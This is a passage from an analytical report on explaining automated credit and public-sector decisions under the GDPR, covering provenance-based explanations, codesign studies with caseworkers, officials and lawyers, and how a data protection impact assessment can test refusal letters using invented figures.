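5. **Sentence.** A language program assembles the parts and tells the applicant that the credit score "was impacted by" the salary in record 960 and the late payment in record 956.

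The final sentence overstates what the query found. The query found records that went into the decision, but the plan uses the word "impact" for this. The sentence would be the same if the salary had raised the score or made no difference to it. "Considered" would be safer. The applicant can at least see that the bank has a late payment on record, and can object if there wasn't one.

Huynh and colleagues rejected generative AI for writing the sentences because it can produce false statements. Their example shows that a fixed template can mislead too. But with a template, a lawyer can correct the verb once, and every later letter will be right.

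### What it cost and who tested it

The engineers met the credit card scenario's 7 requirements with 34 sentences, which took about 30 person-days, or 6.5 hours per sentence. They met the school scenario's 4 requirements with 12 sentences, which took about 3 person-days, or 2 hours per sentence. Huynh and colleagues think the school figure is more typical, because the credit card figure includes part of the work of building the shared software. The engineers could also reuse much of the credit card work. To adapt the wording for schools, they mainly replaced "borrower" with "guardian" and "the bank" with "the school".

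They call two hours an upper bound because the engineers had no graphical tools. That seems optimistic, since the three engineers were among the method's inventors. The estimate also leaves out the legal analysis, the validation and the work of connecting the software to a real bank's systems, which is probably where most of the money would go. The time is a rough estimate too, worked out from the dates of the first and last edits and the share of their time the engineers spent on the project. For the school scenario, this gives about four days at a combined 80% of one person's time, so an error of one day would change the result by a quarter.

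Even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be small for a bank that refuses thousands of people a year. But a lender would need its lawyers and engineers to work closely together throughout. The engineers had to revise earlier work 13 times, sometimes because a sentence needed data that nobody had planned to record.

There is much less evidence that the explanations help anyone. Huynh and colleagues report overwhelmingly positive feedback from eight people at the credit agency and four on a school admissions team. All twelve worked for the organisations that have to do the explaining, and none of the feedback came from refused applicants or disappointed parents. The feedback is good evidence that staff would find the explanations useful, but almost no evidence that the explanations help people contest a decision.

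### Letting people build their own explanation

Visitors to the demonstrator choose from a fixed set of questions. In *Modelling GDPR-Compliant Explanations for Trustworthy AI*, Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani (2021) argue that no fixed explanation of a complex system can suit everyone. A short one will leave out something that somebody needs, and a complete one may run to hundreds of pages, making it hard for readers to find their answers. They also object to having software tailor the explanation to each person, because that software would itself make automated decisions that need explaining.

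They want readers to assemble their own explanation, which they call an explanatory narrative, by exploring the available information. At each step the tool computes

Eₜ₊₁ = p(D, Eₜ, iₜ)

Here D is everything there is to explain, Eₜ is the explanation so far, and iₜ is what the reader does next, such as clicking on a term. The process p returns a new explanation, and the reader continues until satisfied.

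In their example, Giulio asks for the WhatsApp account of his son Marco, a 14-year-old in Italy, to be removed, and an automated system rejects the request. Giulio might first learn that Marco is old enough to consent for himself. If he objects that the GDPR sets the age at 16, he could follow a link to the rule that lets member states lower it, and from there to the Italian decree that sets it at 14. A father who already knew the Italian rule could skip these steps and check whether the system had the right date of birth.

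This approach suits people with unusual questions better than any list of categories, and it gives them the legal reasons that the lawyers in the Explanation Dialogues had found missing. However, Giulio's case is easy because the system applies written rules, and he can read the source of each one. Sovrano and colleagues require data and processes to have a clear symbolic meaning before anyone can explore them, and a model of several hundred decision trees does not meet that requirement. The approach also favours people who know what to ask. A lender that offered only a space to explore would risk failing the Court's test of a concise and intelligible explanation, so it should give the main reasons in a short letter and offer the exploration as an extra.

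### Turning explanations into audit evidence

*XAI-Compliance-by-Design* (2025) instead addresses auditors and supervisory authorities. It proposes software that stores every explanation report, model version and test result in an "evidence bundle" and links each item to the legal provision it supports. A log records the time and stage of each step. The software also computes a hash of each model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A company could set the system to block any new model that lacks explanation reports.

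The framework's developers tested it on 10,000 invented network connections, a fifth of them attacks. A random forest identified attacks with 99% accuracy, and the system produced SHAP and LIME explanations, logs and bundles. The test shows that the parts work together, but since the connections were invented, no person received a decision or an explanation. The design's "decision dossiers" also document decisions to put a model into use, whereas the GDPR gives rights to a person refused because of the model's output.

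A bank could still use the idea to fix its explanation settings in advance and prove later that it had done so. The bank should keep the hashes somewhere it can't edit, because anyone who controls both the file and the log can replace both. The blocking rule also needs strengthening, because it checks only that a report exists, not whether it is correct.

A lawyer also needs to check the legal mapping. *XAI-Compliance-by-Design* cites Article 96 of the AI Act as a source of requirements for compliance records, but that article requires the European Commission to write guidelines. A matrix that links software outputs to the wrong provisions would give a company false confidence, and the legal engineer in the British method should catch this kind of mistake.

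### Does Article 25 make this a duty?

Loredan's dissertation, *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design*, argues that building explanations in from the start is a legal obligation as well as good practice. Article 25 requires controllers to build in safeguards for people's rights, and since the Dun & Bradstreet judgment those rights clearly include the right to an explanation. EU bodies, including the European Data Protection Supervisor and a group of experts advising the Commission, have repeatedly described explainability as a technical measure or a principle of development. A controller must therefore plan for explanations when it chooses its system, and cannot later argue that they are technically impossible.

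The core of this argument is convincing. If a bank must explain each refusal and picks a system that can't support an explanation, it has failed to build in a safeguard it knew it would need. Article 25 also lets an authority act before anyone is refused, whereas Article 15 depends on someone making a request.

The argument is weaker as a guide to what the bank must build. Much of its support comes from expert reports and guidance that don't bind courts. Article 25 requires controllers to take account of cost, risk and the state of the art, and Loredan accepts that this leaves them considerable discretion. Article 25 may require a bank to have some workable way of explaining its decisions, but it is hard to derive a particular method from it.

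Loredan nevertheless leans towards contrastive explanations, arguing that the Court called them appropriate and that data protection experts prefer them. But the Court said only that the Vienna judges could find such a statement sufficiently clear, and only one expert named a favourite method in the Explanation Dialogues, which Loredan cites for the experts' view.

The dissertation's sample explanations are about personalised marketing. In one, a customer learns that their visits to the fitness section led to a 10% discount on sportswear. Such advertising will usually fall outside Article 22 because its effects on people are too small, so the samples don't cover the harder case of explaining a refusal that someone wants to contest.

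Loredan also puts the maximum fine for breaching Article 25 at €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. Under Article 83, the limit for Article 25 is €10 million or 2%, and the higher limit applies to breaches of people's rights under Articles 12 to 22. A bank that refuses to explain therefore faces a higher maximum fine under Article 15 than under Article 25. The claim that no earlier study had looked at explanations in terms of Article 25 is also too strong. A 2021 article from the PLEAD project, by Tsakalakis, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues, had already described explanations as key controls for meeting data protection by design obligations.

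Loredan does raise an unsettled question, because some companies already use systems that cannot explain individual decisions. The Commission's experts suggested that traceability and auditability might serve instead, and a provenance record offers both. The Court has since held that complexity does not excuse a controller from explaining its decisions, so a record of the process alone is unlikely to be enough.

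### Whether provenance explains the model

Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their demonstrator remains a black box. The record shows that the model ran, along with its inputs and outputs. This also limits their answers about excluded data. The lender can safely say that an input was excluded if it never reached the model, but an input that did reach the model may have had no effect.

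How much this matters depends on the model. The invented lender with the short points formula could log the points for each input and the total. The provenance record would then explain the model completely, and a query could retrieve the entire reason for the refusal. The same is true of an authority that allocates school places by applying published criteria in a fixed order. If the lender's model used several hundred decision trees, the lender could log the path through every tree, and the record would be faithful to the model, but no applicant could understand it.

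A lender with such a model has to add a separate explanation method, and can use provenance to keep track of its output. Huynh and colleagues suggest storing SHAP or LIME results in the trace, so that a query can find the inputs that mattered most. They also suggest producing counterfactuals by running the model on altered data and recording the result as a hypothetical decision. They had made a first attempt at this in the loan demonstrator. Either addition would help correct the sentence about the salary and the late payment, because the software would have some evidence of how each record affected the score.

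Bordt and colleagues object that a lender can choose whichever explanation suits it, and this would still apply to the SHAP values. But the trace could record which reference group the lender used for each value. An authority that compared a few hundred refusals would then see whether the lender had switched groups whenever an applicant's time in the job was an awkward reason to give.

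## Codesign with caseworkers, city officials and lawyers

The British team consulted lawyers early, but the staff who later judged its explanations did not help write them. In Estonia, employees of the public employment service drafted their own explanations for an AI tool they use.

The Estonian Unemployment Insurance Fund has used this tool, OTT, since 2020. It is a random forest that estimates how likely an unemployed person is to find a job within 180 days. It uses 60 attributes, including education, language skills, region and whether the person has a driving licence, and lists the ones that affected the estimate.

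### Five consultants design an interface

Weitz, Schlagowski and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining It Your Way*, describe a one-day workshop with two employment consultants and three case managers, all women from the same department. Five researchers took part as well, and each participant received €400. The participants split into two groups according to their jobs and worked through four steps:

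1. They invented a typical colleague and described her tasks, motives and frustrations.
2. They mapped her working day and the software she uses.
3. They listed the problems she runs into, especially with OTT.
4. They chose one problem, drew a better interface on paper, showed it to the other group and revised it.

Both groups chose the same problem, that users don't know how to interpret what OTT shows them. The consultants see six to eight clients a day and rarely mention OTT to them. One said she would not use a prediction in a meeting if she couldn't explain the reasons for it, because this "won't make a good impression on my client". The consultants wanted to know why a client's chances were low, what the client could do about it, and how OTT works in general.

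Their drawings keep OTT's list of factors and add a pop-up for each, with a short explanation and a suggestion. One click would copy the text into the client's action plan, the written list of next steps that consultants send after each meeting. Both groups independently chose text over graphics because their software already showed them plenty of charts, and they could read text faster and reuse it. The lawyers in State and colleagues' study also wanted more text, but mainly because they found the charts hard to understand.

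The sample texts show how difficult this interface would be to build. One says that a client without a driving licence in a rural area will find it harder to get a job because fewer workplaces are within reach. That is probably true, but the reason comes from the consultants' knowledge of rural Estonia, and a random forest contains no such reason. OTT may have learned only that people with licences find work more often, perhaps partly because they have more money. A pop-up that presented the consultants' theory as the model's reason would be easy to understand but possibly unfaithful to the model. The interface could avoid this by showing the model's result separately from the consultants' general advice.

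The consultants trusted OTT although they didn't understand it, because its predictions mostly matched their own and they trusted its developers. But an explanation matters most when the prediction and the consultant disagree, and the workshop did not examine such cases. The researchers also supplied terms such as "fairness" and "control" when participants struggled to describe their problems, so the presence of those topics in the discussion means little. The study is good evidence of what five experienced users want, but the interface exists only on paper, so nobody has shown that it would improve their advice.

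OTT only advises, so Article 22 will usually not apply to what a consultant decides in a meeting. However, the fund also uses OTT to divide case managers' working time. If staff follow the estimates closely, OTT may largely determine, before anyone has met a client, how much help she gets. The Court's reasoning about SCHUFA scores might extend to that use if the effect on her is significant enough. The participants did not design an explanation for a client in that position.

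### A camera car that residents can dispute

Amsterdam uses camera cars to enforce parking rules. Software reads the number plates and checks them against a national register, and an inspector looks at four photos before the city issues a fine. Drivers can view the photos on a website and have six weeks to appeal. This simple explanation system works because the photos are evidence that both sides can check. One official recalled that the city had won a ruling by showing a judge what the car had recorded.

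Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Contestable Camera Cars*, asked what it would take to make more of the city's AI open to dispute. They define contestable AI as "open and responsive to human intervention" throughout its life. This is broader than the right to challenge one decision, because it includes challenging the system itself.

They made a two-minute video with a filmmaker about an imagined camera car that looks for rubbish in the streets. This is speculative design, in which designers present a possible future product to provoke discussion. In the video, residents feel spied on, the software mistakes people's belongings for rubbish, and an outdated model sends the trucks to the wrong places. Residents read an explanation, contact the city, discuss the problem with an official and agree on what to do. The city then labels the cars with their purpose, deletes personal data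 before transmission, has an employee check the images and retrains the model.

The researchers showed the video to 17 civil servants who work with AI and interviewed each for 30 to 45 minutes. The officials commented on a finished idea and did not shape it, so this was not codesign in the strict sense. The video also presented contestability as a success, which may have made the officials more sympathetic to it, but they still found many obstacles.

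Many of these problems had little to do with explanations. Different departments deal with different parts of a complaint, and residents don't know whom to ask. A newly elected council changes policies, but nobody routinely updates the software that carries out the old ones. Contracts with suppliers typically run for three years, so the city may have to wait for the next tender to demand more transparency. One official compared the likely workload to freedom of information requests, where the staff responsible were two years behind.

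Officials also misread technical measures. One recalled colleagues describing a model as 80% accurate when its score of 0.8 measured how well the areas it marked in images overlapped with the real objects. Residents can hardly be expected to understand such measures better than the people who run the system.

Some officials feared that a system responding to complaints would bring back what they called reporting inequality, where residents of affluent neighbourhoods report stray rubbish more often and therefore get better service. The city had tried camera cars partly to correct this.

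A lender would face the same problem. Suppose a fault in its model causes it to wrongly refuse 100 people in a rich district and 100 in a poor one. In the rich district 20 complain, and in the poor one 5 do. If the lender reverses only the refusals that people contest, it helps 25 people, most of them in the rich district. If it uses the complaints to find and repair the fault, it can help all 200. But it would still miss faults that affect only people who don't complain, so it should also check a random sample of refusals.

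Alfrink and colleagues drew on the interviews to describe five ways in which disputes can influence a public AI system:

- People appeal against individual decisions.
- People take part in developing the system.
- People take part in making the policy that the system carries out.
- Developers look for faults in the system by studying many appeals together.
- Policymakers look for faults in the policy by studying many appeals together.

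They think that Amsterdam concentrates on individual appeals and participation in development, and that a fully contestable system needs all five. Their argument is persuasive, but the study did not test whether systems with all five produce better decisions. It does show that an explanation alone can achieve little. The rights in Article 22 of the GDPR concern individual appeals, so a bank could honour them fully and still keep making the same mistake.

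### Public defenders and software evidence

Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, studied people who contest the results of software as part of their work. They interviewed 13 American public defenders, who represent defendants too poor to pay for a lawyer, and four technical or legal specialists who support them. The interviews covered facial recognition, gunshot detection and probabilistic genotyping, which compares a suspect's DNA with a mixture from a crime scene. In some interviews, the researchers used storyboards of possible ways to test such software.

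The GDPR does not apply to these prosecutions. Even in the EU, a separate directive covers police and prosecutors when they process personal data to investigate crimes. The interviews are still useful because they show what a trained advocate needs to challenge a result and where each step can fail.

Several participants believed that police had hidden their use of facial recognition. Officers would run a photo through the software, place the most likely match among photos of other people and show them all to a witness. In court, the prosecution would present only the witness's identification. Because the software's result was not itself evidence, the defence had no hearing where it could challenge the result's reliability.

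One participant asked a software company for its bug reports and learned there were none. Another said police only had to keep a screenshot of the first eight facial recognition results, although the system returned about 200.

**Testing other assumptions.** A genotyping program does not simply report whether a suspect's DNA is in the mixture. It calculates a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(evidence if hypothesis 1 is true) / P(evidence if hypothesis 2 is true)

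Suppose, using invented numbers, that the evidence has a probability of 0.0002 if the defendant and two strangers left the DNA, and 0.0000002 if three strangers did. The ratio is 1,000, which seems like strong evidence against the defendant. But if the alternative is that the defendant's brother and two strangers left it, the probability might be 0.00005, because brothers share much of their DNA, and the ratio falls to 4. Participants complained that laboratories typically tested only the hypotheses that prosecutors gave them. The defence could ask for another run, but some laboratories would tell the prosecutor, which would reveal the defence's strategy.

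When defenders came close to a serious challenge, the prosecution or the company sometimes withdrew the software evidence, or the prosecution offered a better plea deal, before a court could rule. This was usually good for the client, and the lawyers felt bound to accept it, but they learned nothing about the software that could help the next client.

Defenders can struggle to find experts because many specialists work for the government or for the companies that sell the software. In one area, the court did not pay experts who helped the defence until the case ended. A defender whose office had its own experts called the difference "night and day". Some offices also had a lawyer who translated between analysts and colleagues, like the legal engineer in the British method.

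Most of these problems have a counterpart in loan refusals. The EU's rules on disclosure and trade secrets already address some of them, and SHAP explanations also depend on assumptions, through the choice of reference group. But EU law does not fund an expert for the applicant, and someone refused a €5,000 loan will rarely hire one.

A bank can also keep courts from examining its model by approving every applicant who threatens to sue. The applicant should still be able to demand an explanation of the original refusal, but she has little reason to once she has the money. A supervisory authority should therefore look at how often a bank reverses refusals and whether it changes the model afterwards.

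The public defenders' reluctance to reveal their strategy is also relevant to the design of explanation tools. A bank might offer a tool that lets applicants try different data and see the result. If the bank's complaints department can read every query, it could learn an applicant's arguments before she makes them. To prevent this, the bank could let her adviser use the tool without logging who made each query.

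### Lawyers as authors of rules and as intermediaries

Mansi and Riedl (2024), in *Recognizing Lawyers as AI Creators and Intermediaries in Contestability*, argue that designers should treat lawyers as participants in two roles. Lawyers are "AI creators" because they write the rules for how developers may build and test a system. They are "intermediaries" because they interpret those rules for the people involved when something goes wrong and turn the evidence into a case.

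The paper presents no new data, but it gives practical reasons why codesign with lawyers can fail. Law schools teach students "issue spotting", which means finding legally problematic details in a case. A lawyer who sees a detailed mock-up may criticise details of the interface and ignore the wider situation in which people use it. This may partly explain why all six interviewees in the Explanation Dialogues, who judged finished explanations, commented on the format.

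The two professions also use the same words differently. Mansi and Riedl cite legal scholars who use "explainable" for post-hoc methods and "interpretable" for models that can be understood without them. A group of computer scientists uses "interpretable machine learning" for the post-hoc methods. A bank's lawyer and its engineer could agree that the credit model must be "interpretable" and mean different things. Mansi and Riedl recommend what designers call boundary objects, such as diagrams or prototypes that both groups can point to. A sample refusal letter would serve the purpose.

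It is more convincing to describe lawyers as intermediaries than as creators, because few practising lawyers write legislation, and a codesign workshop is more likely to include a company's own counsel than someone who does. Intermediaries also work for clients, and a bank's lawyer and an applicant's lawyer may read Article 15 equally well but want quite different letters. A report of a project that involved lawyers should therefore state whose lawyers they were.

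Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025), in *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, extend the argument to explanations themselves. They think designers should consider the legal situation of people who decide with the help of AI, people subject to those decisions, and the lawyers who represent either. They distinguish legally informative content from legally actionable content. Informative content describes laws and rights, such as the applicant's right to ask for human intervention. Actionable content, such as the debt figure the bank used and the date the bank received it, can become evidence even though it is not about the law.

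The distinction is useful because many refusal letters have a paragraph on people's rights but few of the facts they need to exercise them. But it is still a proposal, illustrated with American healthcare. Mansi, Karusala and Riedl suggest that lawyers and developers work together to study lawsuits and reported harms and find out which information mattered. They have not tested whether explanations with either kind of content help people win disputes.

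Interviews with ten physicians come closest to a test. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) showed them an invented system that recommended drug doses and asked what mistakes the system and its users might make. They avoided mentioning the law so that the physicians would raise it themselves. All ten worried that doctors would rely on the system without thinking, which could count as negligence. Three were unsure how the system would affect the ways they protect themselves from lawsuits. One worried about what a record of rejected recommendations might mean in court.

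That worry applies to credit decisions too. If a bank logs when and why loan officers overrule the software, some may follow the score because it seems safer. The bank could reduce this effect by reviewing officers who never disagree with the software as closely as those who often do.

The physicians may not behave that way, since most said they would disregard the system when it disagreed with them. The interviews support the claim that legal worries affect how professionals use AI, but they don't show what an explanation should say about liability. The physicians also overlooked some legal risks that lawyers have identified, such as a system that improves overall while getting worse at one rare disease.

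### A codesign project with hospital lawyers

In *Drawing Out Legal Risks*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) put some of these ideas into practice over two years. Two American lawyers worked with the researchers as partners, helping to write the interview questions, analyse the answers and develop recommendations. They had a much larger role than the lawyers in the Explanation Dialogues.

Eight other lawyers received invented cases about medical AI. In one, a hospital uses a tool that is meant to remove private health information from a doctor's message before an outside language model translates it, but the tool fails. The lawyers considered the case first for the patient and then for the doctor, and wrote a legal memo. The researchers interviewed them for 15 minutes within two weeks. They chose memos because lawyers learn not to give opinions without preparation, so quick questionnaires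 should be used with care.

The team turned each memo into a flowchart of the questions a lawyer would ask and a diagram of how the parties affect one another. They used these to develop a timeline of measures for the hospital, from choosing a tool to monitoring it. For example, the hospital's contract should require the supplier to measure errors that correspond to harms the law recognises. Similarly, a bank buying a credit model could demand, before signing, whatever it will need to explain each refusal.

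The lawyers thought patients would probably sue but seldom win, because they would struggle to prove a legally recognised injury. Their main advice to patients was to refuse the translation tool. The team wrote its recommendations for the hospital because the hospital had the most power to reduce the risks. The reason is sensible, but the hospital gets a detailed plan while patients, the weakest party, get almost nothing. The researchers acknowledge that the measures do not fully protect patients, and they have not tested whether the measures reduce harm or lawsuits.

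### What the different groups asked for

| Group | What they wanted | What a lender could provide |
|---|---|---|
| Employment consultants in Estonia | Short reasons and suggestions that they can pass on, and a way to correct the system | A screen for loan officers with the main reasons and a field for missing facts |
| City officials in Amsterdam | A human contact for residents, and complaints that reach developers and policymakers | A named contact, and regular reviews of overturned refusals |
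| Public defenders in the US | Notice that someone used software, records, realistic tests, reruns and experts | Stored inputs and model versions, and reruns on request |
| Physicians in the US | Recommendations next to sources they already trust, and clarity about their own liability | Written rules on when an officer may overrule the score |
| People who were refused something | None of these studies asked them | Unknown |

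Some of these wishes conflict. The Estonian suggestions start from the prediction and help the client improve it, whereas an advocate wants to know whether the prediction is wrong. Telling a client to get a driving licence helps her but gives her no grounds for an objection. Both kinds of information can come from the same records, but a designer who has consulted only caseworkers will probably provide only the advice.

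Claims about what affected people want rest largely on argument. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes a loan applicant who learns that the lender refused her because of a short credit history and high debts. She understands the decision but can't challenge it. To do so, she would have to verify her data, test whether changes would alter the outcome and compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. The paper claims that current frameworks provide none of this. That is too strong for the EU, where Article 15 gives her access to her data, but she still has no clear right to compare her treatment with that of others.

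The applicant may also want things that none of these groups mentioned. She might prefer a quick second decision to a better explanation, or want to know about the refusal before she signs a lease.

### The people who did not take part

Each study left out the people affected by the AI systems, for understandable reasons. Unemployed clients may feel ashamed, their files contain sensitive data, and even the five consultants were hard to recruit. Weitz and colleagues recommend including clients in future studies, and Jin and Salehi write that public defenders' views should not stand in for those of defendants. Alfrink and colleagues cite one exception, a 2019 study of how affected communities saw the use of algorithms in child welfare.

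The Estonian workshop shows most clearly why the absence of clients matters. The consultants had no strong opinion about fairness. One didn't think there was a problem because "we decide how to use it", but clients can't decide that. A client who has been out of work for a year, speaks little Estonian and suspects that OTT has lowered her priority would probably have had a stronger opinion about fairness.

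A few clients would not represent all the others. Officials in Amsterdam said that the same confident residents tend to turn up, while people who struggle to read are much harder to reach. Those who come are unelected and speak only for themselves. The city sometimes pays participants and holds events at festivals and community centres. A bank could reach refused applicants through debt advice services, which know many of them and which they may trust more than the bank. It should also invite people who accepted a refusal without complaining, because its complaint files leave them out.

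### When taking part becomes approval

Participation can also make a system more acceptable without making it better. The Estonian researchers asked how to improve users' acceptance of OTT, and at the end of the workshop one consultant said, "I think I will use it more". They took this as a benefit, and it might be one if she now uses OTT with better judgement. But OTT had not changed during the workshop, and she had learned little about whether its predictions were right for her clients. The researchers also never asked in the workshop whether the fund should use OTT at all.

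Some Amsterdam officials saw this danger and thought that government should not hide behind participatory processes. Others described participation mainly as a matter for individual projects, after politicians had settled the legal basis. That is defensible in a democracy, since an elected council has a better claim to decide policy than a dozen volunteers. But participants may then be discussing how a system works when they really object to having it at all.

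In one case, an advisory council on work and welfare gave a negative opinion on a proposal to use AI to assess benefit applications. An official who had helped develop the proposal felt that the council had not fully understood it, despite considerable effort to explain the design. The official may be right, but officials who treat disagreement as a failure to understand will keep improving their explanations instead of reconsidering the plan.

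Article 35 asks controllers to seek data subjects' views where appropriate, so a bank has a legal reason to hold such meetings, but it is also tempted to hold them late. It could guard against this by inviting people before it chooses a model and telling them which decisions are still open. Afterwards it should publish their objections with its replies, and participants should be free to disagree publicly with the result. Freiesleben and colleagues note that decision makers often have little incentive to give people evidence against their decisions, and a codesign group that the bank selects, pays and reports on does not change this. If the bank's records don't show that it changed anything in response to participants, an authority should give their involvement little weight.

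## Testing an explanation system in a data protection impact assessment

A bank that consults refused applicants needs to record their objections and its replies, and can do so in the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) under Article 35. It can also use the DPIA to test its explanations before anyone has to rely on them.

### What Articles 35 and 36 require

Article 35 always requires a DPIA for three kinds of processing: large-scale use of sensitive data or criminal records, large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places, and systematic profiling that leads to significant decisions, such as a loan refusal. Unlike Article 22, it doesn't limit the third kind to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A bank whose employees make the final decision with the help of a score therefore still needs a DPIA, even where it doesn't have to explain the score under Article 15.

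For less obvious cases, the Article 29 Working Party listed nine criteria and advised that a DPIA is usually necessary when processing meets two of them. A lender meets three if it scores applicants, makes automated decisions about them and combines its own records with a credit agency's.

For a lender's explanation system, the four minimum contents of a DPIA would come to roughly this:

- a description of the processing and its purposes: the scoring rule, the sources of the data, and the software, letters and records that make up the explanation system
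- an assessment of necessity and proportionality: why the lender uses time in the job at all, and whether a less intrusive rule would predict repayment as well
- the risks to people: for example, a wrong refusal that nobody notices or a letter that misleads its reader
- the measures against those risks: checks on the letters, a complaints procedure and evidence that both work

The European Data Protection Board, in which the national supervisory authorities work together, has drafted a common form. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) has separate rows for the right of access and Article 22, where the controller lists its measures and discusses how effective they are. It also separates harm that a system causes when it works as planned from harm caused by faults and attacks. For example, an applicant who loses points because she changed jobs after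 caring for a child is harmed by a rule that works as planned, while a letter that describes last year's rule is a fault. Engineers working alone would probably list only the fault.

Many organisations must appoint a data protection officer, an adviser they may not instruct on how to do the job. The lender must ask its officer for advice on the DPIA but may disagree with that advice. On the EDPB's form, the lender sets out the advice and explains what it did in response.

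The lender must review the DPIA at least when the risk changes. A new scoring rule or data source would normally count as such a change, and so should a switch to another explanation method, since that changes what applicants can find out.

When a lender consults the supervisory authority about a high risk it cannot reduce, the authority has eight weeks under Article 36 to give written advice, and six more in complex cases. It can also use its other powers, including banning the processing. But the lender decides whether the remaining risk is high, so a lender that underestimates the risk can proceed without consulting the authority.

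### How Article 35 makes room for codesign

Under Article 35(9), the controller must seek the views of data subjects or their representatives on the "intended processing" where appropriate. The word "intended" implies that the bank has to ask while it can still change its plan, which matters for codesign.

The provision also affects which lawyers can represent applicants. A lawyer from a consumer association or a debt advice service can do so, but the bank's own lawyer cannot. The bank's lawyer's advice belongs in the part of the DPIA about measures.

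Article 35(9) is weaker than codesign. The bank has to ask for views but does not have to follow them, and it may protect its commercial interests while asking, so it could withhold its formula from participants. The Working Party wanted controllers to record their reasons if they departed from the views they received. The EDPB's form has space for people's opinions, or for the controller's reasons for not involving them. An authority should be sceptical if a lender writes "not appropriate" for an automated lending system, since the lender can easily identify refused applicants and has their addresses.

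### Explanations in layers

The legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Gianclaudio Malgieri argued in 2021 that the debate about a right to explanation had become too narrow. The GDPR governs automated decisions partly through individual rights and partly through duties on the organisation as a whole, and they saw the DPIA as the link between the two. To write a DPIA, a controller has to work out how its system behaves and whom it affects. Kaminski and Malgieri want controllers to use that knowledge to give "multi-layered explanations" of the whole system, the groups it affects and the individual decision.

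With invented figures, the lender's three layers might read like this:

- System: we score income, debt and time in your current job, and lend from 14 points. We last tested the rule in March.
- Group: last year we refused 48% of women and 36% of men. Most of the difference comes from time in the job.
- Individual: you had 10 points. Your debt of €6,000, as recorded on 3 May, cost you 12.

The group layer can show whether a system disadvantages one group more than another, which an explanation of a single refusal can't, however accurate it is. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) describes someone who is refused a loan on a bank's website. To show indirect discrimination, she must first show that the bank's practice affects a protected group disproportionately, but she can't see whether the bank refuses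 more women than men.

One objection is that Article 15 gives the applicant no clear right to this layer of explanation, even after the Dun & Bradstreet judgment. Kaminski and Malgieri reply that the DPIA is itself one of the "suitable measures" that Article 22 requires. That reading is possible because the article's list of safeguards begins with "at least". Still, a lender asked for refusal rates by sex will probably decline, and the applicant would have to persuade a court.

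A second objection is that lenders may avoid looking for gaps if they have to publish any they find. The answer is to make measurement compulsory and be more flexible about publication. Discrimination is a risk to people's rights, so a DPIA that ignores it is incomplete whether or not anyone outside the lender reads it.

The third objection is that, in practice, lenders often don't know which groups people belong to. They usually know an applicant's sex but not her ethnic origin. Veale, Binns and Van Kleek (2018), in *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning*, point out that a model can pick up bias connected to such categories even when the data don't contain them, and that the controller is unlikely to hold the information that would reveal it. They suggest tools that help analysts look for suspicious clusters using only partial information. These tools can give analysts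 reason to suspect bias, but they can't produce a figure like 48%.

Layers also add text, and Article 12 requires information to be concise. This objection is the easiest to meet, because the refusal letter can contain the individual layer and link to the other two, just as many privacy notices already link to further detail.

### Four tests for the invented lender

The lender that approves anyone with 14 points now wants to send an automatic letter to the 20,000 people it refuses each year. All figures in this example are invented. The team writes its pass marks into the DPIA before testing, because people who have already seen a result, such as 93%, tend to find reasons to accept it.

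| Question | Measure | Pass mark | Remedy if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the letters true of the model? | Make the change suggested in each of 400 letters and run the model again | The model approves all 400 | Find the cause, then check every letter before sending it |
| Do applicants understand them? | 30 people retell the reason and say what would have changed the result | 24 of 30 | Rewrite the letter and test it on new people |
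| Can applicants find a wrong entry and have it corrected? | The same people get a letter with one false figure, and complaints staff handle their objections | 24 of 30 notice it, and staff correct every error reported | Show the data and their sources, or change the complaints procedure |
| Do letters reveal other people's data or the model? | Search the letters for details of real customers, and try to attack the model through its explanations | No such details, and guesses about who was in the training data no better than chance | Remove the detail or limit what people can query |

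**Faithfulness.** The model approves 372 of the 400 changed applications. The team traces the other 28 to one server that still runs an outdated version of the model, which approved applications with at least 13 points. That server would have suggested an income of €2,100 to the applicant with 10 points. This would have given her 13 points, so if she had reapplied with that income, the lender would have refused her again.

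A pass mark of 100% is strict but fair here, because a statement about what the software would have done is either true or false, and a rerun takes almost no effort. The team updates the server and draws 400 new letters, and all of them pass.

If a sample of 400 letters contains no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, using the rule of thumb of three divided by the sample size. For this lender, that could mean 150 false letters a year. The lender therefore has the software rerun every suggested change on the model version that made the decision and hold back any letter that fails.

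SHAP values would allow no such clear test, since they depend on the lender's choice of reference group.

**Understanding.** Veale and colleagues noted that most explanation tools were aimed at people who use decision-support systems, not people subject to automated decisions, and called for research in real settings. The lender recruits 60 people through debt advice services. Other lenders have refused all of them in the past two years, but their real figures would earn at least 14 points under this lender's rule.

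Each person supplies those figures and receives a letter refusing an imaginary loan. In every case, the lender has overstated the debt by enough to cause the refusal. The participants know they are taking part in a test, but they aren't told about the error until afterwards. Half get a short letter with one sentence about income, and the others get a full letter with all the data, their sources and the points.

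| Letter | Could retell the reason | Noticed the wrong debt |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 27 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Full | 21 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Revised | 26 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

The short letter fails because it never mentions debt, and the full letter fails because people can't find the reason among the details. A team that had tested only understanding would have chosen the short letter. The revised letter gives the reason and the suggested changes first, then the data and their sources, and puts the calculation on the back. The lender tests it on 30 new people, since the first 60 now know what to look for.

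The revised letter narrowly passes both tests. A result of 24 out of 30 means the true rate among similar applicants could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. The participants also have better finances than most people the lender refuses, and they read the letter carefully because the lender had paid them to. The lender should repeat the test after launch.

By setting the pass mark at 80%, the lender accepts that 4,000 refused applicants a year may be unable to say why they were refused. The DPIA should state that number and what other help the lender offers these people, such as a phone call.

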